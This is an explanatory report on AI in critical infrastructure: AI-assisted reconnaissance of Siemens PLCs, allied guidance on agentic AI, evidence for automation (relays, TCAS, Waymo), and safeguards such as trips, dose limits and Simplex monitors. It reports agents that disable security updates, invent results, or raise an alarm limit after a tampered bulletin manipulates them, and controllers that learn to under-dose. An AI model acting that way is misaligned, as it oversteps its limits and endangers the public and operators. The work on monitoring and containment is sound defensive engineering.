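American agencies reported broader activity in August. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the NSA issued with CISA, the FBI and two government departments, describes unnamed attackers who are looking for programmable logic controllers from this widely used family that are exposed to the internet. The attackers use AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring software but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include models designed for safety functions, which a plant may rely on to shut equipment down.

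The agencies think the attackers are probably studying plants and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The recommended defences were already familiar before attackers used AI. Owners should take controllers off the public internet, install security updates, tighten access and watch for unusual commands. The difficulty is having enough people to do this. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical small utility has one IT person responsible for everything from e-mail to the treatment plant's controllers. If AI lets attackers prepare faster, such a utility has less time to respond with the same staff.

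The two problems can occur in the same plant. An attacker who gets into a business network may find the utility's maintenance agent there, and that agent already has write access. Operators may also find it harder to notice a malicious script querying the plant's controllers if the plant's agents regularly query them too.

### The allied guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May, was the first joint guidance from these five countries on AI agents. It sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates them with invented examples.

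| Risk | What goes wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool linked to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A customer-service agent relies on old permissions without rechecking them, and an intruder reaches the refunds system |
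| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates because they require restarts |
| Structural | Faults pass between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs do not show which one made the error |

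The categories overlap. The maintenance agent that raised the alarm limit, for example, had too much access, responded to manipulation and left a log that made the change look normal. Some categories also describe problems that older automation has. The agent that turned off security updates met a badly written target, as conventional controllers do, and the agents' overload resembles the cascade at AWS.

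The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Searching old maintenance logs would probably meet that standard, but setting the chlorine dose would not. The agencies also suggest asking whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the job is worth doing. Their guidance deals mainly with office and business systems and refers readers to the agencies' December 2025 advice for operational technology.

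The agencies' guidance has no legal force, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), although it may influence regulators. It also doesn't estimate how often any of the five problems occurs. An understaffed utility might object that if agents are kept to trivial work, tired people may miss faults that an agent would have caught. The agencies present their caution as temporary, until testing methods and standards mature. They consider it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security with today's methods, which is a strong reason to begin with tasks where a mistake is easy to undo.

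They also recommend having a second agent check the first one's tasks and outputs. Language models tend to share mistakes, so a simple fixed rule or a separate sensor may be a better check.

### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

In February 2026 the research company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), describes a hypothetical example in which a forecasting model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The announcement gives no probability, method or past case to support the prediction. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a national shutdown caused by misconfigured AI.

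Gartner's prediction could come true even if the risk in any one country was low, because it covers many countries over several years. If each of the G20's 19 member countries independently had a 1% chance of such a shutdown each year, the chance of at least one in three years would be 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44%. The prediction would also be hard to score, since Gartner does not define how long or how widespread a shutdown would have to be.

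Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, expects the cause to be something like "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". A similar fault in conventional software has already caused a national disruption. In 2023, a damaged data file led the FAA to halt US departures.

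## When automation without human approval is safer

Many engineers who build safety systems think that requiring human approval for every automated action, an obvious response to forecasts like Gartner's, would cause deaths, and for some systems they are clearly right.

### The argument against a person in every decision

The argument for removing human approval starts with human limits. David Harkey, who heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". People are also inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases separately. Two underwriters' prices typically differed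 by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%. A conventional program would have given the same case the same price every time, even if that price was wrong.

Refusing automation also has victims, but they are harder to identify. Someone killed by a faulty controller appears in an accident report, while someone whom automatic braking would have saved is counted as an ordinary road death. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths under different assumptions about driverless cars. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars when they were only 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and how many people use them.

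An approval step can also fail. Suppose an automatic system shuts down a plant in 999 of every 1,000 emergencies. If a person must then approve each shutdown, and does so in time in 95% of cases, the plant shuts down in only about 949 of the 1,000 emergencies (0.999 × 0.95), and failures rise from 1 to about 51. The approver can prevent unnecessary shutdowns, which may be valuable, but cannot start a shutdown when the system misses an emergency.

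### Why a relay cannot wait

A protective relay, which needs no AI, measures the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a short circuit. A short circuit might raise the current to 20 times its normal level. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the line would heat 400 times as fast. A fast relay and breaker can cut off the current in about a tenth of a second, whereas a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

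The short circuit also threatens nearby power stations. A generator normally turns in step with the grid, which takes the power that the turbine supplies. A severe fault close by leaves that power with almost nowhere to go, so the generator speeds up and moves ahead of the others. For a fully loaded generator that can deliver no power during the fault, the angle it gains is roughly:

extra angle in degrees = 90 × *f* × *t*² ÷ *H*

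Here *f* is the grid's frequency in hertz, *t* is how long the fault lasts in seconds, and *H* is how many seconds the energy in the generator's spinning parts could supply its full output. At 50 hertz with an *H* of 4, the generator gains 11 degrees in a tenth of a second, 70 degrees in a quarter of a second and 281 degrees in half a second. If it was already 30 degrees ahead, a fault lasting a quarter of a second takes it to 100 degrees. Past 90 degrees, the grid's pull on the generator weakens as the angle grows, and the generator may never get back into step. It would then have to disconnect, and the grid would lose the generator's output as well as the faulty line.

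Relays can also disconnect equipment when they should not. During the 2003 blackout, a relay on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio treated heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected a line that had no fault, after which the failure spread far beyond Ohio. In the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected to protect themselves made the high voltage worse. Requiring human approval would not have been a workable fix in Ohio, because the same relay has to act instantly in a real short circuit. American regulators instead required utilities to set relays to tolerate heavier loads.

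### The Überlingen collision

Airliners have a comparable last line of defence, but pilots carry out its instructions. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is conventional software that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders and radio recordings.

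| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
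| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's captain was flying alone because his co-pilot had just gone to the lavatory, but he responded to TCAS in about two seconds. TCAS had already chosen the manoeuvre, so he did not have to diagnose anything.

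The Boeing's crew followed the automated instruction from TCAS and were still killed. TCAS can separate two aircraft only if both crews follow it, or if one follows it and the other stays out of the way. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the design allows crews only one procedure after an instruction to manoeuvre, which is to follow it.

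The investigators blamed others as well as the Tupolev's crew. The controller had noticed the danger too late, and his managers had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. The rules for pilots on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, and a later version of the software can reverse its instructions when one aircraft does not comply.

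The collision is strong evidence that someone must decide in advance whether the person or the machine has final authority in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because TCAS takes over for less than a minute, in one kind of emergency, and controllers prevent most conflicts long before it is needed.

### Automatic systems in fighters and trains

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not acted, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, one design requirement was that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

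Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither count includes crashes that happened despite it. Still, some of the individual rescues are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness from the force of a manoeuvre and could not have approved the recovery when the system pulled the aircraft up.

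Installing the system sooner might have saved lives. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in late 2014 after becoming disoriented, just as the Air Force was beginning to install the system. It saved two other pilots within four months of entering service.

Automatic train protection is also conventional technology. Britain's older warning system sounded a horn when a train approached a signal that was not green, and braked the train unless the driver pressed a button. The horn was the same for yellow and red signals, and drivers pressed the button many times a day. In 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another train, killing 31 people. By the end of 2003, railway companies had fitted much of the network with a system that brakes a train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver cannot cancel this braking by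 acknowledging a warning.

For the next two decades, no passenger in Britain died in a collision caused by a train passing a red signal. Better driver training probably helped too. The new system also depends on the brakes being able to stop the train. In October 2024, a train near Talerddig in Wales slid past its stopping point on slippery rails with its emergency brakes on and hit another train, killing one passenger.

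The US National Transportation Safety Board has identified more than 150 accidents since 1969 that automatic train protection could have prevented. About 300 people died in them. In 2008, Congress ordered railways to install it, and they finished at the end of 2020.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide much of the best evidence that an AI system can be safer than people without a person approving its actions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The paper is peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it. Crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone, or inflated an airbag were each significantly less frequent per mile for the taxis than for human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the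 rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common for Waymo.

Independent researchers have since reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. IIHS gives no confidence interval for that reduction, but a rough calculation from the number of crashes puts it at about 59% to 75%. That range accounts for chance but not for mistakes in judging which crashes people would report. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin,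 where there were few crashes to compare.

Waymo also publishes more recent figures on its website, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes causing injury than its human baseline, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo raises the human crash rate to include the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, its figures show 90% fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. These two figures cover different crashes and periods, so they do not contradict each other, and neither measures the safety advantage of driverless cars in general.

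Driverless taxis also travel empty between customers, when a crash can't injure anyone inside them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars should affect the IIHS result less, because it covers crashes that people would report to the police, many of which cause no injuries.

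The average human driver is also a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver in a new car, although the average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic. Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. At the usual American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the distance Waymo reports. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm, such as the delays to emergency crews when Waymo's cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout.

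Requiring a person to approve each turn of a Waymo car's steering wheel would be impractical and would probably make the car more dangerous. The evidence applies only to Waymo because IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

### When people make a good system worse

People often have time to check an AI system's advice, as a doctor does with a scan, but checking does not always improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people working without AI.

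Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people sometimes rejected good advice. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who were better at the task were apparently also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The losses came mainly from tasks where the choice was between set options. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

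Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of large language models. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a later trial in which 92 doctors were asked how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using only conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is more recent, and human choice added little there too.

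An owner should therefore test the system alone, the operator alone and the two together before adding an approval step. The tests need to include faults, because average accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of whether an operator would catch one disastrous recommendation in 10,000. Preventing that one might be worth many small losses.

### What the successful systems have in common

This evidence defeats the rule that a person must approve every action. Keeping that rule for relays or train brakes would be disuse, the neglect of automation that would help. But the evidence does not justify giving a system authority over a whole plant, because most of the successful systems share features that such an arrangement would lack:

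- The task is narrow. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground and has no say in where the pilot flies.
- Engineers know the safety envelope, the range of physical conditions within which the equipment may operate. A relay's settings mark its edges.
- The response is defined in advance, and it is usually much less harmful than the danger it prevents. An unnecessary train stop makes passengers late.
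- Engineers have tested the system for a long time, including with faults, and the results apply to the version in use.
- Someone is answerable for the system and can change or withdraw it.

Waymo is a partial exception. Driving through a city is too broad a task for engineers to write down the right response to every situation. The company partly makes up for this with a long driving record in particular cities. Crashes are fairly common and each one usually harms only a few people, so researchers can count them before the fleet grows. National blackouts are too rare and harmful for a grid operator to measure a new controller's failure rate this way.

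These features can serve as criteria for deciding when a system may act alone. The table applies them to five examples, assuming that an AI model helps with dispatch and chlorine dosing.

| System | Narrow task? | Known envelope? | Defined response? | Long testing? | Answerable operator? | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Yes | Yes, through its settings | Yes, it opens a breaker | Yes, including simulated faults | The utility's protection engineer | Act alone |
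| Grid dispatch | Partly, if it controls only named power stations | Mostly, but limits change with the state of the grid | Only for small changes in output | Yes for conventional programs, seldom for learned ones | The grid operator | Make small changes alone, propose larger ones |
| Chlorine dosing | Yes | Yes, if engineers set safe doses for changing flow and water quality | Yes, a small change or a switch to the fallback | Depends on the plant, and must include a fouled analyser | The plant manager | Act alone within the range |
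| Driverless car | No | Partly, in a mapped area and suitable weather | Partly, as stopping may block the road | Yes for Waymo in some cities | The company running the fleet | Act alone where its record supports it |
| AI agent with write access | Usually not | Seldom | No | Seldom, as models change often | Often unclear | Read and propose only |

Whether grid dispatch should require human approval depends on the task. Conventional programs already send some generators small corrections every few seconds without approval. Approval makes more sense when restoring power after a blackout, because a mistake could cause another collapse and operators have time to think. Sharma and Pursiainen would require it for restoring supply or rearranging the network, and suggest that one system could switch between kinds of oversight as conditions change. Similarly, the chlorine controller's authority to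 act without approval should end when the water no longer resembles anything in its tests, even if the dose is still within the range.

An agent can meet more of the criteria if its owner narrows its job. For example, the owner could allow it only to switch a dosing pump to its backup when two independent sensors report a fault. But conventional code could do that too. An agent is most useful in situations nobody planned for, where it is hardest to define a safe response beforehand.

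Supporters of faster adoption could object that requiring long testing repeats the mistake Kalra and Groves warned about. A new system cannot build a track record if nobody lets it operate, and people may die while its owner waits. The objection is strongest when the existing alternative is bad. An unconscious F-16 pilot had no other protection against hitting the ground, so even an imperfect system could save lives. A water plant with a working chlorine controller and trained staff has much less to gain from a new AI agent, perhaps a few per cent off its chemical bill. It can therefore limit the agent to making recommendations while the plant collects evidence.

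## Engineering safeguards that limit what an AI controller can do

Once a water company has collected enough evidence, it may want to let an AI system set the chlorine dose itself. The fifth premise is that workable safeguards exist but owners must design them in. The technical part of that premise holds only if the equipment around the AI can stop a wrong setting from harming anyone, even if nobody understands why the AI chose it.

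Some water companies already let AI set chemical doses. In *AI Water Treatment Plant*, South Korea's state water company, K-water, describes an autonomous system that it piloted at its Hwaseong plant until April 2022. A presentation published by the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025) lists the chlorine injection rate among the settings involved. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the AI calculates doses at Hwaseong with minimal human involvement, and K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by 2024.

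A hypothetical water treatment plant illustrates the safeguards. Every five minutes, an AI system chooses a target for the chlorine in the water leaving the plant, normally about 1.0 milligrams per litre, and a conventional controller adjusts the dosing pump to reach it. Engineers have set the safety envelope, the range they consider safe, at 0.4 to 2.0 milligrams per litre.

### One-way links and narrow permissions

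The safest way to send the plant's readings out to the AI is through a data diode, an optical link with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends one-way transfer where plant data has to reach a business network.

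A data diode is enough if the AI only recommends a chlorine dose, because an operator can enter it by hand. An AI that sets the dose itself needs a connection back into the plant, which the owner can restrict tightly. For example, a small gateway could accept one message every five minutes, containing a number and the time, write the number to the single memory location that holds the chlorine target, and discard everything else.

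The gateway has to enforce this because many plant controllers can't. Modbus, a common industrial protocol from 1979, has no built-in way to check who sent a command, so a device that can reach a controller can often change any of its settings. With the gateway, an attacker who took over the AI could still send bad targets but could not do what the maintenance agent did after reading the tampered bulletin, which was to raise an alarm limit.

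The AI also needs its own account, which must not be able to change its own permissions. CISA advises owners to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of other machines and users. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the AI or an operator changed the dose.

### Limits on the dose and how fast it changes

The AI can still send a bad target through a narrow channel, so the plant's own controller rejects any target outside 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre. It also limits each change to 0.02, so moving from the lowest target to the highest takes 20 steps, or 100 minutes, instead of five minutes. This gives people more time to intervene, but it also slows the AI's response to real changes in the water. These limits should be in equipment that the AI cannot reprogram.

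An experiment with simulated water pipes shows why a lower limit is as important as an upper one. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to control five chlorine injection points. The target range in the pipes was 0.2 to 0.4 milligrams per litre, but the networks could choose injections from 0 to 10,000.

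Two standard training methods produced controllers that injected almost no chlorine, probably because the score used to train them combined several goals and was noisy. These controllers were cheap to run and mostly kept chlorine within its bounds, helped by chlorine already in the incoming water. But their infection-risk score was 5.16, compared with 3.63 for the controller trained with the researchers' preferred method. A cap on the dose would not have prevented this under-dosing. Random injections across the whole permitted range violated the chlorine bounds about 36 times as badly as the preferred controller did.

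If a fouled analyser reads low, the conventional controller overdoses the water even when its target is reasonable, so limits on the target don't help. The plant also needs a limit on how much chlorine the pump adds to each litre, a dose calculated from the pump's speed and the water flow. If the water normally uses up 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, a cap of 2.5 leaves no more than 2.0 in the water.

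After a wildfire, ash in the water might use up 2.2 milligrams of disinfectant per litre. A dose cap of 2.5 milligrams per litre would then leave only 0.3, too little to disinfect safely. A person therefore has to be able to raise the cap after testing the water. If the AI could raise it, the cap would no longer protect against the AI's mistakes.

### A trip with its own sensor

A trip is a device that shuts equipment down or moves it to a safer condition when a measurement passes a limit. To count as an independent protection layer, it has to work even if the controller and its sensors have failed. At the example plant, a second analyser feeds a simple relay that cuts power to the dosing pump if chlorine reaches 1.7 milligrams per litre. A backup pump then adds a fixed amount of chlorine to each litre. If the backup fails too, a valve closes and the town draws on its storage tank.

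The trip contains no AI. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report from the international standards bodies on using non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A technician can test the whole trip without knowing how the AI works, by feeding the trip's analyser a strong chlorine sample and checking that the pump stops.

The trip also needs to stay off the plant's network, because an attacker who could reach both the AI and the trip could disable the trip before changing the dose.

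### Returning to the fallback automatically

The plant needs a way to take the AI out of control before conditions become bad enough for the trip. Its fallback is a conventional program that sets the dose from the water flow and a fixed target. Control passes to it automatically if:

- the AI's message is more than ten minutes late
- the AI requests a forbidden target three times in an hour
- the two chlorine analysers disagree by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre
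- the water is muddier or warmer than in any of the AI's tests
- an operator presses the button.

CISA tells owners to set thresholds of this kind for returning to non-AI control, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their incident plans. Connecting an AI creates new ways for the plant to fail, such as a cloud service that stops responding, and staff need to know what the equipment will do in each case.

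The fallback should keep calculating a dose while the AI is in control. Operators can then see whether it still works, and it can take over without a sudden change in the pump's speed. It must also be able to run without the AI's analyser, since a fault in that analyser may be the reason for switching to the fallback.

### Releasing the controller in stages

Engineers can give the AI more authority in steps. They might first run it on a simulator, using old plant records and deliberately false readings, then connect it to a spare controller and pump isolated from the water supply. CISA recommends this kind of testing, with real hardware where possible, before any trial in the live plant.

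In the live plant, the AI can start in "shadow mode", where it calculates doses without applying them, and engineers compare these with the actual doses to spot strange choices safely. But because the AI's doses never affect the water, shadow mode cannot show whether the AI would overcorrect its own mistakes. Only a trial with real control can show that, which is a good reason to begin the trial with a narrow range, such as 0.95 to 1.05 milligrams per litre, in daytime, with an operator watching.

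Simulation can also continue after an AI controller is in use. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a system from a Korean research institute. Every hour, seven AI models predict the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, and a virtual copy of the plant checks each prediction before the real plant uses it. The check depends on the accuracy of the virtual plant, which may share the AI's errors if engineers built both from the same records.

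Each new version needs the same treatment, along with a way to return to the old one, known as rollback. A supplier with 50 customers could run the new version at one plant for a month, then at five plants, then at the rest. Engineers should rehearse the rollback, because a hurried one can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital. If the controller keeps learning after installation, they also have to save copies of it so that they have an earlier version to restore.

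### DeepMind's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres were an early industrial example of many of these controls. DeepMind, Google's AI company, began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators said carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the direct-control system worked.

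Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with low-confidence predictions and chose the most efficient remaining action that met its safety constraints. It sent this action from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

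Google also monitored the AI continuously for violations and maintained constant communication between the cloud and the equipment. If a violation occurred, the cooling automatically moved to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could override the AI or switch it off at any time, which returned control to conventional rules.

Google deliberately limited its data center cooling AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which sacrificed some energy savings. The AI's savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives a figure of about 40% for the earlier recommendation system, though the two figures may not cover the same buildings or conditions.

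The account comes from the developer and gives no count of how often the AI violated a constraint or the fallback took over. Its list of eight safety mechanisms does not include a separate set of sensors, so a false temperature reading might have caused errors in both the AI's decisions and the local checks. The approach is still a useful model for a water plant because the final check took place on site, under limits the operators set.

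### When to switch: the Simplex architecture

The plant's fallback rules are a simple version of the Simplex architecture, a design for using a controller that nobody can prove safe. Crenshaw (2008) credits the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which one controls the process. The simpler controller only has to keep the process safe or bring it back to safety. It doesn't have to do everything the high-performance controller does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

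Switching at the edge of the safety envelope would be too late, because a physical process keeps moving after control changes hands. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which meet every safety limit, from recoverable ones. From a recoverable state, the verified controller can keep the process within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable:

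switch to the verified controller if the next state might lie outside the recoverable set

For chlorine that is too high, this becomes:

switch if *c* + *r*(*T* + *d*) ≥ *c*<sub>max</sub>

Here *c* is the current chlorine level, *r* is the fastest it can rise, *T* is the time until the monitor's next check, *d* is how long the fallback needs to stop the rise, and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the top of the envelope. Suppose chlorine can rise by 0.04 milligrams per litre each minute, the monitor checks every 5 minutes, and the fallback needs 10 minutes. The level could rise by 0.6 in those 15 minutes, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 1.4 to keep chlorine below 2.0. If chlorine can fall by 0.02 a minute, the same reasoning puts the switching point at the low end at 0.7.

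The AI's targets of 0.8 to 1.2 fit between those points. If the pump could raise chlorine by 0.1 a minute, the upper switching point would drop to 0.5 and the AI could never run. Limiting how fast the pump can speed up gives the operator more time, and without that limit the monitor may have no safe range in which to let the AI run. Checking every minute instead of every five would also widen the range by raising the original upper switching point from 1.4 to 1.56.

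The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returned control as soon as chlorine fell below 1.4, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. The plant could instead wait until the level has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 for an hour. Switching abruptly between controllers can itself do harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example of equipment sensitive to abrupt changes.

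*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller and depends on the monitor and the verified controller working correctly. Simplex therefore cannot replace the trip, which has to work even when the monitor is wrong.

### A test with a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this design on two machines controlled by small neural networks. One was a pendulum that the network had to balance upright by moving an arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability score, where 0 meant perfectly balanced and 1 marked the edge of the region from which the verified controller could recover. The monitor switched to the verified controller when the score reached 1 and back to the network only when the score fell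 below 0.1.

When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose balance under the network's control. The monitor switched to the simpler controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then the network took over again.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor. Its monitor measured distance with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and reduced the rover's maximum speed as it neared an obstacle, stopping it if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swayed between the walls, but the monitor limited its speed and it finished the course without crashing.

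These were demonstrations, with no estimate of how often the monitor would fail over thousands of runs. The pendulum's monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, although Nesti and colleagues say a full guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out to save computing time, because they had estimated the recoverable region cautiously, and because the problem that prediction guards against never arose in their experiments. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete control cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

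The rover's network and its monitor got their distance readings from the same LiDAR, so a false reading could have misled both. The test is good evidence that a monitor can contain a network's bad decisions, but it did not cover bad sensor data, the fault behind both 737 MAX crashes.

### How reliable the trip has to be

Engineers rate trips by how often they fail when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that has to act no more than about once a year, SIL 1 means it fails in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 emergencies. Each higher level lowers that range tenfold, so a SIL 4 trip fails in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 emergencies.

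A safety integrity level (SIL) rating applies to the whole trip, from the sensor to the switch that cuts the power. Suppose the sensor fails in 6 emergencies out of 1,000, the relay in 1 and the switch in 3. The trip would then fail in about 10 out of 1,000. Even with a perfect relay, it would fail in about 9, so a vendor's claim that its relay is "SIL 3" is little evidence of how reliable the whole trip is.

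Reliability also depends on how often staff check for hidden faults. If these faults occur λ times a year and staff check every *t* years, the chance that one is present at any given moment is roughly λ*t* ÷ 2. An analyser that fouls twice a year would be out of action about 1 time in 12 with monthly checks, 1 in 52 with weekly checks and 1 in 104 with checks twice a week. A trip that relies on this analyser can therefore fail as rarely as 1 time in 100 only if staff have time to check the analyser about twice a week.

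### Adding up the layers

A layer-of-protection calculation estimates how often a dangerous error gets past every safeguard. Suppose the AI issues a dangerous setting once every two years, the trip fails 1 time in 100, and the operator fails to respond in time 1 time in 10. If those failures are independent:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 harmful events a year

That is one every 2,000 years on average. If the dangerous settings come from a faulty sensor that the trip also uses, the trip gives no protection:

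0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 harmful events a year

Harm is now 100 times more frequent, although the plant still has an AI controller, a trip and an operator. The operator also needs an independent reading, because someone who sees the same false reading has no reason to act.

| Arrangement | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trip and operator both independent of the AI's sensor | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
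| One dangerous setting in ten comes from a fault that also disables the trip | 0.0055 | About 180 years |
| Trip always shares the faulty sensor | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Trip and operator both rely on the faulty sensor | 0.5 | 2 years |

The second row is based on the same reasoning as the beta factor for shared failures. A 10% overlap makes harm about 11 times more frequent, so an owner may gain more from separating the sensors than from buying a better trip.

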